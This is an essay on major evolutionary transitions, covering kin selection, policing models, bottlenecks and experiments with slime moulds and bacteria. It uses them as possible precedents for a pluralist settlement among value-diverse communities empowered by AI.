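# Major evolutionary transitions as precedents for a pluralist settlement among AI-empowered communities

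## What a major evolutionary transition is, and the parallel drawn from it

A major evolutionary transition is a change in which units that reproduced separately come to reproduce as parts of a larger unit. Animals, the most familiar result, descend from single-celled organisms that fed, moved and divided on their own. An animal's cells still take in nutrients, copy their DNA and divide, but mostly only as much as the body needs. Skin cells divide to replace those that wear off, for example, while most nerve cells stop dividing.

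Cells mutate as they divide, and a mutant that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants. Tumours grow in this way. Why doesn't this competition destroy the body long before it can have offspring? The same question arises for genes that share a genome and bees that share a hive, and biologists have at least partial answers in each case. The answers may also bear on whether communities with different values, each served by powerful AI, could in future live side by side without competition forcing them to give up what they care about.

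### Two meanings of the term

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the subject its present form in their 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Jablonka, in *Evolution of information in major transitions*, counts eight transitions in the book's list. The book characterises a transition in two ways, which the philosopher Samir Okasha quotes and compares in a 2022 article of the same title. The first is as a change in how living things store and transmit information. The second is as a change after which entities that could once replicate independently "can replicate only as part of a larger whole".

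Some events fit only one of the two accounts. When DNA replaced RNA as the store of genetic information, no group of free-living organisms merged into a new organism. The same is true of the origin of human language. The origin of the animal body fits both accounts. Cells joined into a larger unit, and they also needed a second system of inheritance, in addition to the DNA sequence, to pass on their specialised state when they divided, so that liver cells would produce liver cells.

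Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, keeps both the new unit and the new way of transmitting information in his revised theory because the two so often appear together. Okasha accepts that they may be linked but would define a transition by the new unit alone, and would remove the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, sex and language from the list. He finds the idea of a "way" of transmitting information too unclear to define anything, and he thinks a general theory is possible only for events that are really alike. The narrower definition is also the useful one for a comparison with human communities, because how a molecule stores information has little bearing on how rivals stop competing.

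West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, also take the narrower view and add a condition: besides depending on one another to reproduce, the parts must have so little conflict left among them that biologists can treat the group as one organism. Four cases appear both in their list and in that of Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*:

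- genes that joined into genomes;
- two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, that merged into the eukaryotic cell, the complex kind of cell found in animals, plants and fungi;
- single cells that became multicellular organisms, which by one estimate that Okasha cites happened at least sixteen times;
- insects that became colonies, as in honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites.

West and colleagues also count some partnerships between species as major transitions, such as that between aphids and the *Buchnera* bacteria that live inside them. Many cooperative groups fail their test. The cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, for example, can live alone for many generations and gather into a multicellular fruiting body only in harsh conditions. The gathered cells are also in enough conflict that some can gain by not cooperating.

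### Units, collectives and cheaters

A lower-level unit is a part that could compete with its fellow parts, such as a gene, a cell or a worker bee. In the comparison with human affairs, the lower-level unit is a community. The collective is the whole that lower-level units make up, whether or not it counts as an individual.

A Darwinian population, a term from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, is a set of things that vary, reproduce, pass on their traits and differ in reproductive success because of those traits. Its members need not be organisms. Darwinian populations can also nest inside one another, which Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares to a set of Russian dolls. Honeybee colonies vary and produce new colonies that resemble them, so they form a Darwinian population. The bees in each colony, the cells in each bee and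 the genes in each cell also form Darwinian populations. Selection can act at all these levels at once, and what helps a unit at one level may harm the collective above it, as in Rainey's example of cancer.

Rainey reports an experiment in which selection at the two levels conflicted. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 wells of a plastic plate with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. A well with equal numbers of each looked yellow. The bacteria were the lower-level units and the wells were the collectives. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded half the wells and started two new ones from each survivor, using about 100 cells for each new well. When they picked the survivors at random, the green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds, because green cells grew faster. When they kept the wells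 closest to yellow, both strains were still there at the end. Selection among wells outweighed selection within them only because the experimenters controlled the births and deaths of the wells from outside.

A cheater is a unit that takes the benefits of a collective while contributing less than its share or reproducing at the others' expense. It doesn't need a mind to do this. Szathmáry describes parasites among the earliest replicating molecules that copied themselves faster than the molecules that helped them and gave no help back. Some biologists have objected that the word wrongly suggests intent, but Ghoul, Griffin and West, in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, defend it with a formal definition that applies across species. The more serious risk is seeing cheaters where there are none. Okasha, citing work by Paul Rainey and others, warns that researchers who study bacteria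 have called any substance a microbe secretes a "public good" without checking that making it burdens the microbe or that it benefits others. If it does neither, a cell that doesn't make the substance is not cheating.

### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

In *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, the biologist David Queller divides transitions into fraternal and egalitarian, a distinction he first drew in a 1997 review of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book. Fraternal transitions unite similar units, usually kin, while egalitarian transitions unite unlike units, which may belong to different species.

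| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Nucleus and organelles in a complex cell, genes in chromosomes |
| Units | Alike and exchangeable | Unlike and not exchangeable |
| Initial advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
| Reproductive division of labour | Yes | No |
| Control of conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |

The entry on reproduction shows the sharpest contrast. Most cells in a body will leave no descendants in the next generation, and most worker bees have few or none. Natural selection can favor this because relatives that carry the same genes reproduce in their place. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies its energy, was not related to its host. Both partners therefore had to keep reproducing, and kinship could not restrain either of them.

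Authors differ on what restrained conflict between the partners in egalitarian transitions. Queller's table lists mutual dependence, whereas Szathmáry's summary of the same distinction between fraternal and egalitarian transitions lists fairness in reproduction. Dependence alone will not prevent conflict if partners that cannot live apart still gain by outbreeding each other, as they may. The difference matters for human communities with different values because they are unlike units, and so resemble the partners in an egalitarian transition more than the cells of a body. Kinship, which controls conflict in fraternal transitions, is the control these communities are least able to borrow.

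### The pluralist settlement

In a pluralist settlement, communities with different values keep their own ways of life under a few enforced common rules that limit conquest and runaway expansion. For example, a religious order, a secular city and a society of space explorers might each run its own affairs with its own AI systems, as long as none seized the others' territory or multiplied until it crowded them out.

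The settlement is meant to avoid two outcomes. One is open competition that erodes values. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a contest so intense that leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and perhaps consciousness itself disappear because keeping them is a competitive disadvantage. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The other outcome is one set of values fixed for good. Assadi points out that AI systems that enforced the laws and made the main decisions would not age or die, could keep exact copies of their goals, and might be reset if those goals drifted. A civilisation run this way could preserve its values indefinitely, including any mistakes in them. Objections to a single world authority long predate AI.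 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces the fear that such an authority would become a tyranny to Kant, and also describes the worry that it would erase distinct cultures. The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Earth a status report*, adds rot, suicide and a ban on expansion to the risks of a single global system.

Assadi's definition of choosing the future includes any compromise that the dominant parties could have bargained their way to beforehand, so a settlement would count even if it satisfied nobody completely. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* comes near the idea of such a settlement when it calls for a cooperative framework that can handle many kinds of intelligence with many kinds of goals. An audience member at Carlsmith's talk came closer, asking why not agree to permit every value system except the "locusts", Carlsmith's name for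 those that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if the dangerous values turned out to be few, but he did not grant that they were, and he wanted each of the other ways in which good values might be at a disadvantage examined first.

### The argument by analogy

The case for looking to biology has four premises.

1. Unchecked competition among communities would erode what they value.
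2. Living collectives met a problem of the same form: lower-level units could gain by competing in ways that damaged the whole.
3. Identifiable mechanisms solved that problem, among them common descent, policing by other members and fair rules for sharing out reproduction.
4. Those mechanisms, or equivalents of them, are available to communities with powerful AI.

If all four hold, a pluralist settlement has precedents in nature. No single author seems to make the whole argument. It is reconstructed from several, most of whom wrote about one part of it for other purposes.

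Assadi defends the first premise most fully, using the rise of agriculture as a historical example. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased, nearly everyone ended up farming, and nobody had decided that humanity should.

Carlsmith separates two ways in which competition might do such damage. The first is an arms race, in which every party would prefer smaller arsenals and so has a reason to agree on limits. The second is competition with "locusts", which would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Locusts are harder to deal with. There is no bargain to offer them, because they want the burning itself, and anyone who wanted the galaxy for some purpose couldn't copy them without destroying it. This undermines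 a common reply to worries about ruthless rivals, that people with good values can copy whatever strategy the rivals use and differ only in what they do with the resources they win. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this the strategy-stealing assumption.

The premise holds only if competitive pressure continues. Assadi names three things that could each stop it: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If defence had that advantage, communities could be safe within their own borders and ignore their rivals. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. Carlsmith is surprised that anyone feels sure about this, and neither he nor the commenter has much evidence. Carlsmith also allows that a world of locusts might keep some things of value, since beings able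 to build spaceships would have to be intelligent and might well be conscious.

There is less support for the second premise. An online essay, *Learning from major evolutionary transitions*, describes the transitions as stable solutions to "multipolar traps", in which each party follows its own incentives and the group is worse off. That description fits arms races well. The biological cases may also apply where negotiation is impossible, since cells and genes cannot negotiate. Tumours are held in check without their cooperation, and a defence against locusts would have to work the same way. Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* likens nation states to bodies and citizens to cells, but notes that Darwinian conflict persists inside societies, in markets, politics and the pursuit of status.

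The third premise rests on decades of biology, but the biologists qualify it. West and colleagues conclude that active repression of competition played a relatively minor role at many key points, and that how groups first formed mattered more. This is a difficulty for the analogy, because existing communities can set up a police force far more easily than they can change how they came together. Okasha doubts that principles general enough to cover every transition will explain much about any one of them. He also notes that the vast majority of bacterial and archaeal lineages never went through a transition, so the famous cases may be rare events that needed unusual circumstances.

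Hardly any literature addresses the fourth premise. Rainey connects major transitions with AI in his two papers, but he asks whether humans and AI systems could merge into a new kind of individual, a prospect he regards with some alarm. He does not ask whether separate communities could use AI to keep the peace while remaining separate. To defend the premise, someone would have to show, for each mechanism, what would serve the same function among communities and why a community strong enough to break the rules would accept it.

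## When competition inside a group pays

A mechanism that limits competition has to change what a cheater can gain or lose. A few simple models show how these gains and losses add up for any lower-level units that live in collectives. Biologists who use these models usually call the collective a group and the units its members.

### Selection at two levels

Suppose the number of offspring a member leaves is 1 plus 5 times the share of cooperators in its group, minus 1 if the member itself cooperates. Group A has 8 cooperators among its 10 members, and group B has 2 among its 10. Offspring behave as their parent did and belong to the same group.

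| | Cooperators before | Success of a cooperator | Success of a non-cooperator | Total offspring | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 | 5 | 42 | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Group B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 | 2 | 18 | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 (50%) | | | 60 | 34 of 60 (57%) |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises from 50 to 57 per cent in the whole population. This happens because most cooperators live in group A, which produces more than twice as many offspring as group B.

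Cooperators lose ground within each group because cooperating takes more from a member than it gives back. If one cooperator in A stopped cooperating, the group's share of cooperators would fall by 10 percentage points. That member would lose 0.5 from the lower share but gain 1 by no longer cooperating, so its own success would rise from 4 to 4.5. The group's total would fall from 42 to 38.

The overall rise in the share of cooperators depends on one group having more of them than the other. If 5 members in 10 cooperate in each group, both groups produce 30 offspring, so neither outgrows the other. Cooperators still lose share inside each group, and their overall share falls from 50 to 42 per cent.

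Even a large difference between groups helps cooperators only briefly. If A and B continue under the same rule, without exchanging members or founding new groups, cooperators reach about 64 per cent of the population after three rounds and then decline. By then nearly everyone descends from A, where the cooperators' share has been falling from the start. Between-group selection can maintain cooperation only while something keeps renewing the differences among groups, and a single group has no such differences.

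The general form of this calculation is the Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), Price extended it to several levels of selection in 1972, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton used it to bring group selection and kin selection (selection for helping relatives) into one theory. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it for any trait that can be measured. For the share of cooperators it becomes:

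ΔP = Σ (Δqᵢ) pᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ (Δpᵢ)

P is the share of cooperators in the whole population, and pᵢ is their share in group i. Group i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the population, and its descendants make up a fraction qᵢ′ of the next generation. Δ is the change in a quantity from one generation to the next, and Σ is the sum over all groups.

The first sum measures selection between groups. In the example, A's share of the population rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and B's falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so the sum is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. The second sum measures the change inside the groups and is −0.053. Together they raise the cooperators' share of the population by 0.067, from 50 to 57 per cent. When the two groups are identical, the first sum is zero.

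The equation is true by definition, which some critics count against it. Frank quotes Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology, and other critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank believes he was the first to call it a tautology, and he didn't mean it as an insult. He argues that much of mathematics and statistics restates one thing in another form, and that a restatement is useful if it reveals hidden relations. He accepts that the equation in its most abstract form can't be used to follow a population through many generations. In the example, the prediction comes from the rule for success, and the equation only divides the result between the two levels.

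Relatedness also explains why cooperators gained. In the example, the average cooperator lives in a group that is 68 per cent cooperators, and the average non-cooperator in one that is 32 per cent. The gap of 0.36 is the relatedness within groups, which Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, defines as the slope when the group's make-up is regressed on the individual's own. A cooperator gives up 1 and gains 5 × 0.36 = 1.8 from living among more cooperators than a non-cooperator does. Under this rule, cooperation spreads whenever relatedness is above 0.2. Relatedness in nature usually comes from common descent, but the calculation requires only that similar individuals live together and pass on their behaviour.

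### The tragedy of the commons

Members of a group rarely face a simple choice between cooperating and not. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, let competition vary by degree. His starting point is a model of the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more and all of them end up with less:

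w = (z/Z)(1 − Z)

Here w is a member's success, z is the effort it puts into competing with its fellow members, and Z is the average effort in its group, including its own. The ratio z/Z determines the member's share of the group's output. That output is 1 − Z, which falls from 1 when nobody competes to 0 when the average effort is 1. For example, a herder who overgrazes a common pasture gets a larger share of the grass, but less grass grows.

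A level of effort is stable when no member can gain by competing slightly more or slightly less.

1. Multiplying out the equation gives w = z/Z − z.
2. Suppose everyone makes the same effort, and a mutant then raises its own by a small amount e. Some of its group-mates are relatives with the same mutation, so the group's average rises too, by re, where r is relatedness.
3. The mutant's share, z/Z, grows by about e(1 − r)/Z. The second term of the equation costs it e.
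4. Gain and loss are equal when (1 − r)/Z = 1, which means that Z = 1 − r.

Members gain by competing harder when their effort is below 1 − r, and by easing off when it is above 1 − r, so the stable effort is 1 − r. The group's output is 1 minus that effort, which equals r.

With r = 1, as among genetically identical cells, a mutant's effort always equals its group's average, so competing wins it no extra share. Effort falls to zero and output reaches its maximum of 1. With r = 0.25, the value for half-siblings, effort settles at 0.75 and output at 0.25. Every member would do four times as well if none competed, but a member that reduced its effort alone would do worse.

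Relatedness (r) never falls to zero in this model. Frank points out that each member of a group of N is 1/N of the group, so r is 1/N even when strangers come together at random. Ten unrelated members would produce a tenth of what they could, and a hundred would produce a hundredth. Communities with different values would start near this minimum unless something other than kinship linked their fortunes.

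### Adding police

Frank then gave each member a second trait, a contribution to policing the group:

w = [A − ca + (1 − A)(z/Z)] × [1 − (1 − A)Z]

The new symbols are a, the effort a member puts into policing; A, the average policing effort in its group; and c, what a member loses by policing. Members divide a fraction A of the group's resources equally, however hard anyone competes, and compete for the rest. Policing also prevents the same fraction of the damage that competition does to output.

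In a population without policing, competitive effort is 1 − r and everyone's success is r. A rare mutant that puts a small effort e into policing loses a fraction ce of its success to the cost. Because some of its relatives police too, the average policing effort in its group becomes re, which raises the group's output by a fraction e(1 − r). Policing therefore spreads when c is less than 1 − r, which Frank writes as r < 1 − c.

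In a group of half-siblings (r = 0.25), policing can spread at any cost c below 0.75, but when r = 0.9 the cost must be below 0.1. A fully policed group gives each member 1 − c and an unpoliced one gives r, so policing can start to spread exactly when members would do better in a fully policed group.

In this model, policing is more likely to spread when group members are less related, because unpoliced groups of unrelated members do so badly. When a group produces a tenth of what it could, even a slight reduction in competition raises its output by a large proportion. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing prevents little further competition and may use more resources than it saves.

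In the 1995 model, policing suppresses the effects of competition but not the effort put into it. Once policing can spread, it rises towards its maximum, and competitive effort rises too, towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)]. With r = 0.25 and c = 0.5, this limit is 6, while an average effort of 1 is enough to reduce an unpoliced group's output to zero. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, which is safe under high pressure but explodes when brought to the surface. If a pluralist settlement worked this way, its collapse could be worse than never having had one. The danger is smaller when the act of competing harms the competitor itself. Frank's later version of the model includes this harm, and effort then tends to fall once policing is strong, because most of it is wasted.

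In the later version, Frank divided each group into a stronger and a weaker half, and the stronger half did more of the policing. With a policing cost of 0.1, members with 7.5 per cent more resources than average put in twice the average policing effort, and those with 7.5 per cent less put in none. If the same held among communities, enforcement would fall mainly to the strongest, which would also be the hardest for others to restrain.

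### Who pays for the police

Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, rebuilt Frank's model with explicit genes for competing and for policing, in populations of full-sibling or half-sibling families. They calculated selection within and among families separately, much as in the Price equation. Their stable levels of competition, 1/2 for full siblings and 3/4 for half-siblings, match Frank's formula, and so do the fitness losses at which policing can begin to spread.

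Calculating selection within and among families separately changes how his result should be understood. Within a family, selection always opposes policing that lowers the fitness of those who do it, because the other members share the benefits of a more productive group without that loss. Policing spreads because families with more police do better than families with fewer. If the level of competition is fixed, higher relatedness helps policing. Selection among families favours it about twice as strongly with full siblings as with half-siblings.

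Low relatedness favors policing only when competition evolves too. It leads to fiercer competition, which makes policing more valuable, by enough to outweigh the weaker selection among groups. Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing is a product of kin selection, not an alternative to it as some biologists had supposed. This makes Frank's result less encouraging for unrelated communities than it first appears. Low relatedness gives them more to gain from policing, but it doesn't solve the problem of getting anyone to contribute to it.

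Brandvain and Wade also found many stable mixtures in which some members police the group and others leave the policing to them. New mutations can move a population from such a mixture towards the outcome Frank predicted, but only if they arise in the right order. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the square of the mutation rate, and Brandvain and Wade doubt that many species last that long.

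A more damaging objection concerns how Frank's equation treats the fitness a member loses by policing. The equation multiplies the whole first bracket, including this loss, by the group's output, so the loss shrinks as selfishness spreads and almost disappears in a ruined group. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) noticed this in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*. When they dropped the assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

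A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a policing effort of e has a fixed cost of ce, whatever the group produces. The effort raises output by r(1 − r)e, so policing spreads only if c is less than r(1 − r). That product is largest when relatedness, r, is 0.5, and it approaches 0 as r approaches 0 or 1. The highest c at which policing can spread drops from 0.75 to just under 0.19 for half-siblings, and from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a hundred unrelated members.

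El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing never became complete if it could not fully repair the damage done by selfishness, and that it was harder to evolve in large groups and where relatives competed with one another. More favourably for a settlement, policing persisted more easily than it spread from scratch, so the hard part may be getting it started.

Members of a group can contribute to policing without obeying it. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* (Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues, 2013) models plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Each plasmid makes an inhibitor that slows the copying of every plasmid in the cell, and each has a target to which the inhibitor binds. A plasmid with a less sensitive target can contribute its share of the inhibitor and still copy itself faster than its neighbours. Selection within a cell favours such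 disobedience, but cells overloaded with plasmids grow more slowly, so selection among cells works against it. In the model, stable restraint required both policing and obedience to evolve. A community that helped pay for the enforcement of common rules while quietly exempting itself would be acting much like the insensitive plasmid.

### Three levers

A group's output can rise above r only if something makes its members succeed or fail together, punishes competition or fixes each member's share. Each changes a different part of the calculation.

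Tying members' fates together reduces what each can gain at the others' expense. In Frank's model this means raising relatedness, r, so that a member that competes harder is surrounded by others doing the same and wins little extra share. Raising r from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the group's output. As in egalitarian transitions, mutual dependence alone is not enough to restrain competition. Unrelated members in the model all live on the group's output and still destroy most of it. A stronger tie between communities would have to prevent any of them from prospering while the others declined.

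Punishment makes competitive effort less rewarding. Suppose a member lost a fraction of its success equal to its effort, so that an effort of 0.3 reduced its success by 30 per cent. With r = 0.25 and no other policing, the stable effort would halve, from 0.75 to 0.375. Each member's success would rise from 0.25 to about 0.39 even after the penalty, not counting the resources used for enforcement.

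The loss that punishers take on is harder to justify when punishing brings no immediate benefit. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, examined this case with a model of ostracism. Cooperators can expel selfish members after a first period, at some loss and risk to themselves, and those who remain live in a more cooperative group during a second period. Members that cooperate but leave the expelling to others do better than the punishers in their group. Punishment can still spread if the group's later success makes up for enough of the punishers' loss, and it spreads more easily when that loss is small and the second period counts for more. Here too, competition between groups limits the free-riding.

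Fixing the shares removes the reward for competing. If every member receives the same share whatever it does, the ratio z/Z is always 1 and the equation becomes w = 1 − Z. Extra competitive effort then only lowers the output on which the member depends. The stable effort is zero at any relatedness above zero, even among strangers in a group of N, whose relatedness is 1/N. Frank's policing works partly by enforcing equal division of a fraction A of the resources. The standard biological example is the lottery that gives each chromosome in a pair an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm.

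Natural selection may have trouble establishing such a rule. Frank considers a host that randomises which of its microbes pass to other hosts. The microbes would in time evolve to compete less, but the host gains nothing until they do. Selection would favour the lottery only if groups of hosts competed strongly enough over that longer period. Communities, unlike hosts, could agree to fixed shares because they expected a later benefit, but they would still need a way to stop the strongest from taking more than its share.

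## Shared fate: common descent, bottlenecks and the problem of cancer

Shared fate means that a unit can succeed only if the whole collective does. A skin cell is close to this position, since its genes can reach the next generation only through the copies in the body's eggs or sperm. Those copies exist because almost every animal starts life as one cell, the fertilised egg, a stage biologists call a single-cell bottleneck. In Frank's model, members of a group don't compete at all when their relatedness is 1, and the bottleneck brings the cells of most bodies close to that figure.

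### How a bottleneck limits cheaters

Suppose a simple organism has 100 cells, 10 of which are cheaters that divide faster than the rest and do none of the work. If it reproduces by breaking in half, each half starts with about 5 cheaters among its 50 cells, the same 10 per cent as its parent. The cheaters keep multiplying in both halves, and after enough generations every body is full of them. All the bodies decline together, leaving few differences between them for selection to act on.

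Now suppose that each offspring grows from one cell, picked at random. Nine times in ten that cell is a cooperator, and the new body has no cheaters until a mutation produces one. Otherwise the body consists entirely of cheaters, with no cooperators to exploit. If it cannot feed itself or reproduce, that line of cheaters ends with it.

The bottleneck turns variation within the parent into variation between its offspring. In the earlier example of groups A and B, cooperators gained only while the groups differed, and those differences disappeared after a few rounds. A one-cell stage renews the differences in every generation. It also gives bodies a reliable form of heredity, because an offspring that grows from one cell of its parent tends to resemble that parent.

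The cells in each body now have the same genetic interests. *Multicellularity in animals* explains that selection then favours any trait that increases the reproduction of the whole group, even one that makes a cell sterile.

Mutations still produce new cheaters after the bottleneck, and a cheater that becomes an egg can pass through the next one. Many animals make this harder by setting aside the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, called the germ line, early in the embryo's development. If any cell in the body could become an egg, a mutant that divided quickly would have more chances of founding the next generation. With a separate germ line, a mutant liver cell cannot become an egg, however many times it divides. Plants separate their reproductive cells much later, so a mutation in a growing shoot can end up in that shoot's seeds.

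Bottlenecks may have evolved for reasons other than controlling cheaters. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* offers a simpler explanation, based on a mathematical model. A group that sheds one cell at a time stays as large as possible, and large groups may survive better or produce more offspring. On this account, protection against cheaters could have begun as a side effect.

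Whatever its origin, a bottleneck works by removing differences within the collective, and those are what a pluralist settlement is supposed to protect.

### Clonal and aggregating groups

Some organisms, such as the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, become multicellular without a bottleneck, when cells that have lived apart gather. If common descent matters, these groups should be less tightly integrated than groups whose cells stay together after dividing.

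Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested this prediction on 168 species. In 149 of them the cells stay with their parent cell, so the group is a clone. In the other 19 the cells come together and may be unrelated. The clonal species belong to 12 separate lineages, and in 9 of these the organism can complete its life cycle only as a multicellular group. This is true of none of the 5 lineages whose cells come together. If the way groups form made no difference, the probability that all 9 would be clonal is less than 1 in 100.

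Clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had roughly a hundred times as many cells on average, but this difference was not statistically significant because the numbers varied so much across so few independent origins. Fisher and colleagues first assumed that relatedness shaped the other traits, not the reverse. The main correlations held without this assumption, though a correlation cannot show which change came first.

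*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* made a narrower comparison and reached a different result. Organisms with a strict single-cell bottleneck don't have significantly more cells or cell types than multicellular organisms without one, but they are more likely to separate their germ line early. The paper suggests that bottlenecks contribute to complexity indirectly, by making an early germ line possible, which reduces conflict enough for new cell types to evolve. The two results are compatible because a group can be clonal without a strict bottleneck. Some cyanobacteria, for example, reproduce by releasing small clumps of related cells.

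### Slime moulds among strangers

*High relatedness is necessary and sufficient to maintain multicellularity* (2011), by Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and a colleague, reports an experiment that removed kinship from a species that normally has it, the amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, to test whether cooperation would survive. When these amoebae starve, roughly 10,000 of them gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and becomes a fruiting body. About a fifth of the cells die to form a stalk. The rest climb it and turn into spores, so a cell that avoids the stalk gains at the expense of those that build it.

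Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* describes how the team bred 24 lines of amoebae for 30 rounds. In each round they harvested the spores and spread about a million of them together on a fresh plate, so that a new mutant mostly met cells without its mutation. They then mixed the evolved amoebae with their ancestors in equal numbers. Strassmann reports that 18 of the 24 lines showed significant evidence of cheating the ancestor, meaning they contributed more than their share of the spores. About a third of the evolved clones could not make fruiting bodies when grown separately, so they could persist only by exploiting others. Strassmann and Queller had found no such clone among more than 2,000 from the wild, where the amoebae in a fruiting body are usually close kin.

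In a second experiment, the team measured how often mutation produces these cheaters by growing 90 lines and repeatedly restarting each from a single amoeba picked at random. The amoebae never formed fruiting bodies, so selection could neither favour cheaters nor remove them. No line lost the ability to fruit in nearly 100,000 opportunities across all the lines, so the true rate is unlikely to exceed about 3 in 100,000 per generation.

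The team calculated that, at such a low rate, amoebae descended from one cell could divide for 100 generations or more before cheaters ruined cooperation. A single cell needs fewer than 60 doublings to produce as many cells as a blue whale has. But a whale would be much harder to protect from cheaters than a colony of amoebae the same size, because its cells go on dividing for decades after it is fully grown and one tumour can kill it, while a few cheaters among billions of amoebae do little harm.

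Other experiments mostly agree. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, confirmed in the same species that high relatedness limits cheating by keeping cheaters and cooperators apart. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* describes the same breakdown at low relatedness in the fungus *Neurospora*. Its threads can fuse with those of other individuals, which lets cheaters in, but in nature a recognition system restricts fusion to close relatives. By contrast, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, compared populations of the slime mould and did not attribute the differences in selection to cheating. Low relatedness may therefore change a population in other ways.

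Existing communities that form a settlement resemble aggregating amoebae more than the cells of an embryo. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, a study of the genes involved when slime moulds lose the ability to fruit, points out that organisms formed by aggregation need additional mechanisms to reduce conflict because they don't develop from a single cell.

### When cheaters become the offspring

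Cheaters can sometimes be useful to a collective. *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the bacterium in Rainey's experiment with red and green strains, can evolve cells that produce a glue, which holds them together in a mat on the surface of a liquid, where there is more oxygen. Mutants that make no glue soon appear, share the oxygen and multiply until the mat collapses. If a descendant of one of these cheaters regains the ability to make glue, it can start a new mat, and the cheaters would then have served as a germ line between the old mat and the new one.

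Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, tested whether selection could turn this into a regular life cycle. Each line started from one type of glue-making cell and had six days to form a mat and produce cheaters. The cheaters then had three days to produce new glue-makers, and the experimenters used the most common new type to found the next mat. In a first trial, all 120 lines died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the cheaters did not appear in time.

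In the main experiment, the team divided 120 lines into 15 sets of eight and replaced each line that failed with a copy of a surviving line from its set. After ten generations, all 15 sets still had living lines. The evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors, even though their mats contained fewer cells. In one line, a mutation created a genetic switch that quickly turned glue production on and off, and this line took over all eight places in its set.

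The team also ran a treatment that excluded the cheaters. Each new mat grew from a single glue-making cell taken from the old one, so these lines had a single-cell bottleneck, and they competed with one another in the same way. They did not evolve the same control over their life cycle, and the success of the mats did not diverge from the success of the cells. A bottleneck and selection among collectives were therefore not enough to produce these changes. However, the gain in offspring mats was statistically modest, and success is hard to compare across levels when it is measured in mats at one level and cells at the other.

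In the follow-up study *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let cells from different lines compete during the stage between mats. Selection then favoured fast-growing cells at the expense of the traits that helped groups. The lines had to stay separate while spreading as well as while living in mats.

### Lifetime monogamy

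An insect colony cannot grow from one cell, since each worker develops from its own egg. The nearest equivalent is a queen that mates with only one male in her lifetime. Boomsma (2009) argues in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* that permanently sterile castes arose only in families of this kind.

A daughter can pass on her genes by leaving to have offspring or by staying to help her mother raise siblings. Her relatedness to her offspring would be 0.5, and so would her average relatedness to the siblings, provided that they all have the same father. Because the two values are equal, helping passes on more of her genes if it produces even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If the mother mates equally with two males, average relatedness to siblings drops to 0.375, and a helper has to raise four siblings for every three offspring she gives up. With many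 fathers, the ratio approaches two to one. *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality* likens the lifelong pair to the sperm and egg that join irreversibly in one fertilised egg.

Biologists tested the idea in 2008 by comparing 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants, using a family tree to reconstruct how often ancestral queens had mated. Sociality had evolved separately in eight of the lineages they examined, and in all eight the ancestral queens most likely mated with a single male. Queens that mate with many males, as honeybee queens do, appeared later. High levels of multiple mating occurred only in species whose workers could no longer mate and replace the queen.

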